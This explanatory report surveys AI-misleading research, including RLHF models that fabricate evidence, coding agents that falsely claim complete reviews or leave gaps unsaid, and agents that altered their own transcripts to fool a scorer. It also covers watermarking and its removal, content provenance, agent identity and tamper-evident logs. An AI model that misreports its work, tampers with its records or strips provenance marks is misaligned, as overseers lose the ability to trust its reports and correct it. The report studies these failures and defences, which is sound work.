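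*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, though it does not claim that any of its objections is decisive. It argues that the story depends on easily measured goals having a much larger advantage over other goals in machine learning than they have among people and their institutions. Hospitals already have flawed targets, and inspectors, journalists and patients expose some of them. The slow catastrophe requires AI systems to exploit measurements faster than people can correct them, and the story is not evidence that AI systems will do so.

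*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a scenario in which people use AI systems to build better measurements. This works for a time, but AI systems do a growing share of all work and can eventually deceive every sensor, so nobody can distinguish a good world from one that only appears good. The story ends with humanity dead or disempowered.

Christiano writes that in this story alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he places the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the three were independent, the probability of a result at least that extreme on all of them would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. They are surely not independent, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely. Other routes could also lead to a similar outcome. Still, the story is better read as an illustration of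 a mechanism than as a prediction. Readers disagreed about whether it shows a failure to coordinate or a failure to align the AI systems, and Christiano answered that every AI system in it is misaligned.

Another objection is that people would take the work back once they grew suspicious. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this would stop being possible after people had delegated to something like 100 billion AI "employees", because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them from trying. His reply depends on that enormous scale, since a company with one unreliable agent can still hire an accountant.

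### What training for approval did in an experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested on a small scale whether training a model for approval makes its outputs look more correct than they are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and further training steers the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

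In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Wen and colleagues compared how evaluators judged each model before and after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
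|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings collected for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings of chatbots in general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were no less diligent after the model's training. They still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. On the questions, the trained model fabricated evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

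When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. However, the models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have done better. In the programming task, the reward was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human approval. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similarly simple ones.

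### How often agents misreport their work

Coding agents now produce long reports that developers often read instead of the work itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 such reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. The paper counts a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so some of these claims may be true.

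Much of the evidence in the reports was genuine. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the code to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another announced that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Resolving a disputed report typically took three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, and some cases took far longer.

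Yang and colleagues looked at whatever work developers requested. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security faults, and recorded which files each agent opened. They counted a file as covered if even one distinctive line of it reached the agent, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

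An agent that leaves a review incomplete can still report honestly by admitting it. Agents did so in 19.6% of the incomplete runs. They claimed the review was complete in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%.

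Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they covered every file. When agents admitted a gap, they missed even more, 76.8%, but their users had a reason to keep looking.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. The share of misleading reports is 80.4% among incomplete runs and about 55% among all runs.

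A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the answers, but readers with only the agents' reports recovered 52.0%. When asked, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A supervisor could therefore have obtained much of the missing information by asking the agents, but a supervisor who doesn't know about a failed attempt is unlikely to ask about it.

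Developers acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards Anthropic released with its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work. METR has also described agents that fabricated accomplishments, and it found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

In all of these studies, researchers could identify false reports because they had a separate record of what happened. The owners of the vault have no such record, so catching today's false reports would not solve Christiano's problem.

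### Error, flattery or deception

A false report can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. The system may make an honest error because its information or reasoning is wrong. It may have learned to flatter because training favoured reports that please whoever grades them, whether or not the system aims to mislead anyone. Or it may deceive deliberately, when it has the truth available but reports something false to make someone believe it.

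One test for honest error is whether the agent had the right information. Smyth and colleagues' agents did, in that their own records showed which files they had opened. But an agent can lose track of a long record, or repeat a false claim from another agent that did part of the job for it. Questioning the agent right after its report would help. If it claims a complete review and then correctly lists the files it never opened, it probably knew the claim was false. Smyth and colleagues avoided such questioning so that the task wouldn't look like a test.

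The direction of the mistakes is also informative, because honest errors should sometimes make the work look worse than it was. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study made an error of this kind when it reported 14 outstanding tasks instead of ten. The large share of overstated successes in their collection seems to indicate a bias towards good news, but the collection would probably have leaned that way even if the agents did not, because users have little reason to challenge a report that is too modest. A fairer test would sample reports at random and count understatements as carefully as overstatements.

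Researchers can identify learned flattery by changing the reward and checking whether the false reports change with it, as Wen and colleagues did. Only developers can easily do this for commercial agents. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then gave models impossible tasks in training and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, because nobody ran the same test on a model without it, and the reviews were tedious rather than impossible.

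The model could have formed this habit even if graders never rewarded a false claim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if the training tasks were easy enough for the model always to finish, every claim of completion would have been true. The model could then have learned either to finish tasks or just to say it had, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by searching its training data for false claims of completion that earned high scores.

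Calling a false report deliberate deception requires evidence that the agent meant to create a false belief. For example, an agent might write in its reasoning that it means to hide something, or report honestly only when it expects someone to check. The agents that altered their own transcripts in July, because they expected a scorer to read them, come closest to deliberate deception. They were also trying to satisfy a grader, so flattery and deception can overlap. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' study faced no pressure to conceal anything. If they had planned to deceive, they might have tried to hide the records that contradicted them, but the study describes no such attempt. This is only weak evidence against a plan, since the agents may never have considered that anyone would look.

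Reading a model's internal activity may not yet be a reliable way to detect misleading output. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which earlier researchers had used to identify flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model that its makers had deliberately trained to write them. The method did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training for approval.

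## Marks placed on AI output

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator deliberately adds to its output so that software with the right key can find it later. It can help show whether a particular company's AI system produced a text, picture or recording, but not whether an agent's report is honest. Detectors that judge content alone must rely on whatever differences happen to exist between human and AI output.

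### Counting the favoured words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) summarises a simple way to hide a signal in these draws, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. A hash function turns a secret key and the last few tokens into a random-looking number, which determines how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list. The model adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before drawing. The split changes as the last few tokens change, so a token that is green at one step may be red at the next.

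Anyone with the key can repeat every split and count the green tokens. In text without the watermark the count follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of *n* tokens contains *G* green ones, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

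Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Unmarked text would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would contain 130 or more green tokens. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would flag the text at 117 green tokens.

The mark is much easier to detect in a longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green, as they are here, z is only 2.1 for a text of 50 tokens but 8.5 for one of 800. A large bonus also strengthens the mark, but it damages the writing because the model chooses green tokens almost exclusively. The bonus has little effect where the model has no real choice. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible token, whichever list it is on, so mathematics and computer code carry weaker marks than essays.

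### SynthID's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text puts its signal in the random draw of each token and leaves the model's scores unchanged. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a small tournament for every token. The system makes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses it to derive several functions that each give every possible token a value of 0 or 1. With three functions, the system draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. The first function decides which token in each pair advances. The higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. The second function decides between the remaining four in the same way, and the third picks the next token from the last two. To test a text, the detector averages its tokens' values over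 all the functions, and marked text should average higher than unmarked text.

A single match shows why this need not distort the writing. Suppose the model gives "grey" an 80% chance and "overcast" 20%, and the system draws two candidates. Both are "grey" 64% of the time, both are "overcast" 4% of the time, and there is one of each the remaining 32% of the time. In those mixed draws the key determines the winner, and across many contexts each word wins equally often. "Grey" therefore wins 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, which is the model's original probability. But its chance is 96% in contexts where the key favours "grey" and 64% where the key favours "overcast", and only someone with the key can tell which contexts are which.

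This guarantee holds for single tokens, on average over the seeds, when each match has two competitors. Dathathri and colleagues extended it to whole responses by leaving repeated contexts unmarked, which somewhat reduces the variety between responses. They also describe matches with more competitors, which give a stronger mark but affect quality. In their experiments, which generally used 30 rounds, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best existing methods of both kinds, including the green-list scheme.

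The paper's largest experiment covered nearly 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini. Google sent some of the traffic to a model that watermarked its responses and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on marked and unmarked responses. The differences were not statistically significant, which is good evidence that users did not mind the watermark, even though Google was testing its own product. The experiment did not test whether the watermark survives editing. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI output.

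Google now uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID for text, and the company has since added it to many older models. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), but it built its own system for text.

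Image and audio watermarks hide a faint pattern in the pixels or sound rather than in the choice of words. A picture has far more places to hide a pattern than a paragraph does. OpenAI combines a watermark with Content Credentials, which are signed data attached to the file, because a screenshot discards the signed data but the watermark may survive. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures for how often it survives.

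### How often the text mark survives

OpenAI introduced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports how it performed in the company's tests. The false-alarm target for the unedited passages was 1%. The edited passages come from a separate test, so the two figures for unedited text of 400 tokens differ.

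| Passage | Share in which OpenAI's detector found the mark |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, unedited (separate test) | about 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words changed | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words changed | 17% |

The drop is steep even though three quarters of the words in the last row are still the model's own. Xiang Li, who helped write the technical report on textGrain, explained to Desmarais for *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the mark on each token depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions.

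The green-list example shows how quickly this adds up. If each split depends on the last four tokens, a token counts as evidence only when it and the four before it are intact. Changing 10% of tokens at random leaves 59% of positions usable (0.9⁵), and changing 25% leaves 24%. In the worked example, the surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about 18 at 10% and about 7 at 25%, and z would fall from 4.2 to 2.5 and 1.0 respectively. TextGrain differs in its details, so this explains the general pattern of OpenAI's results but not the exact figures.

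A detected mark is still useful evidence. At 200 tokens, the detector is about 80 times as likely to flag a marked passage as an unmarked one. Failure to find a mark is much weaker evidence. If the 1% false-alarm rate also applies to the edited passages, the detector finds no mark in 83% of the heavily edited AI texts and 99% of the human ones, so an investigator learns almost nothing from that result.

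These are the developer's own results, on questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. OpenAI found much lower rates for mathematics and warns that success under ideal conditions does not guarantee reliability in everyday use.

### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, which includes at least plain copying.

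One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed output answers the original request as well as the old one did. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, if repeated, can lead from any good answer to practically any other. Mathematicians call this a random walk that mixes well.

A watermark with few false alarms can mark only a small fraction of the good answers to a request, since otherwise the detector would flag many good answers that people wrote themselves. An attacker who can keep moving from one good answer to another for long enough ends up at a nearly random one, which is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even to know which watermarking scheme was used.

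The result is so general because the new text need not mean the same as the old one. A student who hands in a generated essay can accept any essay that would earn the same grade. Someone who needs the text to make a particular false claim has fewer options, but often still many, because the same claim can be expressed in many different sentences.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks applied to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The average z-score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low for a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate to flag. Scores for the other two schemes also fell below that detection threshold. GPT-4, used as a judge, only slightly preferred the watermarked originals to the altered versions. Llama 2 is old, but Zhang and colleagues argue that progress favours the attacker, because a model that can write good answers can usually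 recognise them too.

The assumption about random changes is the easier one to doubt. It is plausible for essays and news stories, where nearly every sentence has many acceptable versions. In a long program or a legal contract, one small change can make the whole thing fail, and the good answers may lie in separate clusters that small steps cannot connect. Zhang and colleagues anticipate the extreme case, in which a request has exactly one good answer and the generator therefore has no freedom to mark it. Between these extremes, how well the random walk mixes has to be tested by experiment.

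The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which can catch people who copy and paste AI output, make mass deception harder, and help developers keep AI output out of their training data. Most AI text that reaches a reader probably comes from people who didn't try to hide its origin, but the most harmful fabricated records are more likely to come from people who did.

### Who can look for a mark

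Readers cannot see these marks, so someone has to run a detector, and the developers hold the detection keys. OpenAI lets anyone check an image or audio file but restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a similar arrangement for text, open to eligible bodies such as regulators, the police, news media and fact-checkers. The companies have reason to be careful, because even a 1% false-alarm rate means many false accusations when someone checks many texts.

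Each detector also recognises only its own company's mark. A fact-checker with an anonymous text would have to check it with every developer, and each check would add to the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

Outsiders have trouble even confirming that a model is marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for a watermark in Claude's output without having the key. He repeatedly asked the model to write a fixed phrase followed by one of four words, then checked whether the preceding text tilted the choice in a consistent direction, as a watermark would. The method had worked on a small model he marked himself, but in ten initial set-ups it never detected a mark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one.

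Desyatirikov then redesigned the test and found a tilt in Fable's choices that two related, unmarked models lacked. He still had to call the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions more than others. A small unmarked model from another developer also showed a tilt of about the same size, so a tilt alone does not prove a watermark. After Anthropic extended its watermark to the two related models, one of them developed the same tilt in the same pattern, with no refusals, which is more persuasive evidence. Anthropic's claim is therefore probably true, but a careful outsider needed thousands of queries to reach that conclusion.

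### From the file to the viewer

On social media, a mark helps viewers only if the platform checks for it and shows the result. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, detection systems, Content Credentials and invisible watermarks. Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard signal or when the user discloses using AI.

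TikTok's figure is large, but it does not show what share of AI videos was labelled, because a company cannot count the ones it missed. An independent audit could estimate that share by posting videos of known origin and recording which ones viewers see labelled. Platforms may also have mixed motives for labelling. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports comments by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who says that developers will have to work with platforms to make marks visible, and points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that something is AI-generated.

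Labels also affect how viewers judge videos without them. Suppose AI made 20% of the videos in a feed, and the platform labels 60% of those and no genuine ones. About 9% of the unlabelled videos are then AI-made, so a missing label justifies somewhat more trust. Now suppose AI also made 20% of the videos about a war, but the people faking footage use generators that leave no mark, and the platform labels only 5% of the fakes. About 19% of the unlabelled videos are then AI-made, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a video is genuine. A viewer who has learned from holiday clips that AI videos carry labels could easily trust unlabelled war footage just as much.

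The presence of a mark can also mislead. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. If a witness in Minab wrote an accurate account of the school strike in Persian and a relative had Claude translate it, a detector would correctly find the mark. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the account could then call it AI-generated, which would be true in a narrow sense. Text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread may contain too few of Claude's word choices for a detector to find the mark.

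### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check does not count as review. Artistic and satirical works may disclose more discreetly, and personal use is exempt.

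These duties began on 2 August 2026, and nobody has to label content made before then. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that this extension has expired. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

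The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling in June, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are good enough. The code does not require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. This exemption is technically sensible because short texts hold too little evidence of a watermark, but it covers most emergency alerts, text messages and social media posts.

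According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026), the Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Desmarais points out that no clear legal benchmark exists, so it is uncertain whether textGrain complies. One could equally argue that a watermark that disappears from most passages after a moderate edit is not robust, or that doing much better is not feasible.

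The EU rules also affect practice outside the EU, though unevenly. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI turns textGrain on by default only for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and developers elsewhere can opt in.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires large providers to include hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026 and requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata. They already apply to platforms, which must mark an item as suspected AI output if they find signs of AI generation but no hidden label. This rule allows for files whose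 makers did not cooperate, but the labels are only as reliable as the platform's detector.

### Output that nobody marked

Every watermark depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. SynthID-Text changes only the step that draws the next token, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have also trained models to produce a watermark from their weights alone, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove it. Article 50 binds companies that put systems on the market, but it does little to constrain an anonymous operator with a copied model.

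A watermark could help even after the operator has lost control of a released system, if the system still runs on its developer's servers. The mark would remain in whatever the system wrote, and a victim could use it to identify which company to call. A watermark might have shortened Hugging Face's search for the source of the July attack, though probably not by much, because the agents left mainly commands and code, which carry little watermark signal, and an unreleased model did most of the damage.

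An agent running on a copied open-weight model would leave no such trace. No developer's detector would flag its messages, just as none would flag a person's own writing. Enough editing would also get a marked system's message past the detectors. Someone who receives an unmarked shutdown confirmation therefore cannot conclude that a human sent it.

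## Proving that a record, a person or an instruction is genuine

Someone who receives an unmarked shutdown confirmation can still ask the sender to prove who they are. Authentication is the reverse of watermarking, because people with genuine material attach proof that others can check, and a forger without the right key cannot produce it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) treats detecting fakes and authenticating genuine material as complementary. Authentication has the clear advantage of needing cooperation from honest people rather than forgers, but it protects only the records that someone has signed.

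### From the shutter to the viewer

Content Credentials are the best-known tool of this kind for pictures, sound and video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the open standard behind them, and its explainer describes the process from creation to display.

When a camera that signs its files takes a news photograph, its software calculates a hash of the file, a fixed-length number that changes completely if anyone changes a single pixel. The software puts the hash into a manifest with statements about the picture, such as when and where the camera took it and whether AI played any part. The camera then signs the manifest with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

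A example with small numbers shows how signing works in RSA, a widely used method. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the picture's hash is 4. The camera raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives a signature of 16. To check the signature, a viewer raises 16 to the power of 3 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the picture so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

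The viewer also needs to know who owns the public key. A certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, for example, a particular company's camera. C2PA (2025) uses the same type of certificate as secure websites and signed PDFs, with a chain of signatures that leads back to an authority on a trusted list. The viewer's software checks the signature, the hash and the certificate, then displays a badge or a summary.

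If the newspaper crops the photograph in a compatible program, the program signs a new manifest and lists the original as an ingredient. An incompatible program leaves a gap in the history, and the next person to sign implicitly vouches for any changes made in between.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a staged photograph, or that the statements in the manifest are true, since a signer can enter false ones. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". C2PA agrees, but its explainer also describes a badge signalling that the picture is "authentic and intact", and a hurried reader could easily take "authentic"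 to mean "true".

### The Nikon certificates

Nikon brought Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. It suspended the service about a week later, after the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to validate a picture from an uncertified camera. In the following weeks he also got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

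The suspension only prevented new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. Nikon also invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those of honest photographers, and told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance.

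Even so, the picture of the pug continued to pass. The checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool to change the default, and said he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

The camera's signature on the pug image was cryptographically valid, but the camera had not taken the picture. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, provides for trusted time-stamps, which let a checker establish whether someone signed a file while the certificate was still valid. Time-stamps would have helped little here because the fault was present from the first day, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted.

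### Combining methods and securing the camera

Anyone can strip a manifest from a file, and many online platforms do so when users upload pictures. Young and colleagues studied whether a watermark and a fingerprint could make up for a missing manifest. A fingerprint is a hash that stays much the same after small edits, so software can match an altered copy to an entry in a database. The researchers assumed that a secure online service had created and signed the file with all three methods, and they listed 60 combinations of results that errors and attacks could produce.

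Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file had a valid manifest whose hash matched, or the manifest was missing but a watermark led to a stored copy whose hash matched. A fingerprint match alone was never enough, though Young and colleagues consider it useful to forensic investigators.

One third of the combinations does not mean one third of files, because most pictures online have no credentials. Young and colleagues expect most checks to find nothing until the standard is more common. Both successful routes also require an exact match, so a photograph that a social network has compressed will usually fail unless the network signs the new version. Microsoft's frankness about these limits is more credible because it helped to found C2PA, but The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that it is unclear whether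 the company will follow its own recommendations.

The study also examines attacks that mislead people about what a credential means. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of the graves in Minab, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. A checking site that displays only "modified with AI" would be accurate, but it would help discredit a real event. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is and what the original looked like, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

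A camera or laptop is harder to secure than an online service because its owner controls it. Hardware can stop the private signing key from being copied, but on most computers it does much less to stop the wrong program from using the key. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot provide high-confidence provenance. They consider phones easier to secure because phones can keep the signing program separate from other apps and even from the owner.

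Manufacturers are also moving the signature closer to the lens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the raw pixel data at the sensor and processes the picture on Apple's servers. This makes it harder to insert a fake between the sensor and the signature, but developers raised the possibility that someone could photograph a fake image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to address that with a depth check that distinguishes a three-dimensional subject from a flat display. The check can't detect a staged scene, because the scene has real depth, and Sony offers it only for still images, although people find videos hardest to judge.

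### People, agents and authority

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant exists and has not already received a credential. The holder can then use the credential on each website under a different pseudonym, so that neither the websites nor the issuer can link the accounts.

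The credential mainly limits how many fake accounts an operator can create. In a hypothetical case, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts on a site that accepts one per credential would need to buy 10,000 credentials. At $20 each from people willing to sell, they would cost $200,000, making mass deception expensive rather than impossible. The credential also cannot show who is typing, so if a person gives an AI agent access to it, the agent will pass the same test.

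Researchers have proposed identifiers for AI agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Chan considers IDs most warranted for systems that make payments or contact people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that responders could use the identifier to restrict one harmful agent without stopping the others.

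With an identifier of this kind, Hugging Face might have known in July whose agents it was dealing with. But an agent that is breaking its operator's rules has no reason to attach one, and an intruder does not wait for the target to ask for identification. It would be more reliable for the operator's network to attach the identifier to everything that leaves it, whatever the agent does, though this would fail if the agent found another way out. Identifiers could also be stolen, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges.

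The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should also be separate from its decisions about what to try.

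A separate identity for an agent matters because many people give agents their own passwords. If a finance manager does this, the bank's records show that she made a payment even when her agent made it. NIST concedes that existing standards do not yet meet all ten principles. In April, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026) to work on credentials that tie an agent to the organisation controlling it. W3C community groups can publish specifications, but these are not official web standards. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents.

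Identifying an agent also doesn't show what its user authorised. A bank may correctly recognise the finance team's agent but not know whether anyone wanted a particular payment. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, has set up working groups on this problem, and PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* lists verifiable user instructions among their aims. A user would sign an instruction, such as to pay one supplier up to €500 this week, and the bank would check the payment against it.

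Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for proving that an instruction is genuine. NIST warns that people who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site. NIST points to an alternative in which the user approves a "flight plan" beforehand and other software stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

### Logs that reveal tampering

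One of NIST's principles is that an agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose the finance team's agent makes three payments, of €120, €450 and €75. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from zero.

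| Entry | Payment | Hash | Payment after tampering | Hash after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 | 120 | €120 | 120 |
| 2 | €450 | 182 | €45 | 774 |
| 3 | €75 | 732 | €75 | 141 |

Changing the second payment to €45 changes its hash and every later one. An auditor who wrote down 732 as the final hash would see that it is now 141 and know that the record had been changed, even though the third entry is untouched. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because a payment of €1,447 would give the same hash as €450. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

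The auditor needs a copy of the final hash because an agent that can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all the hashes, making the new chain consistent. The team therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot reach. If the team does this once an hour, the agent has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

A hash chain also preserves any false entries written to it. Some of the agents in July made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. An agent that writes its own log can enter the false command from the start, or enter nothing. It would be better for the bank's payment system to write this log, because every payment has to pass through it.

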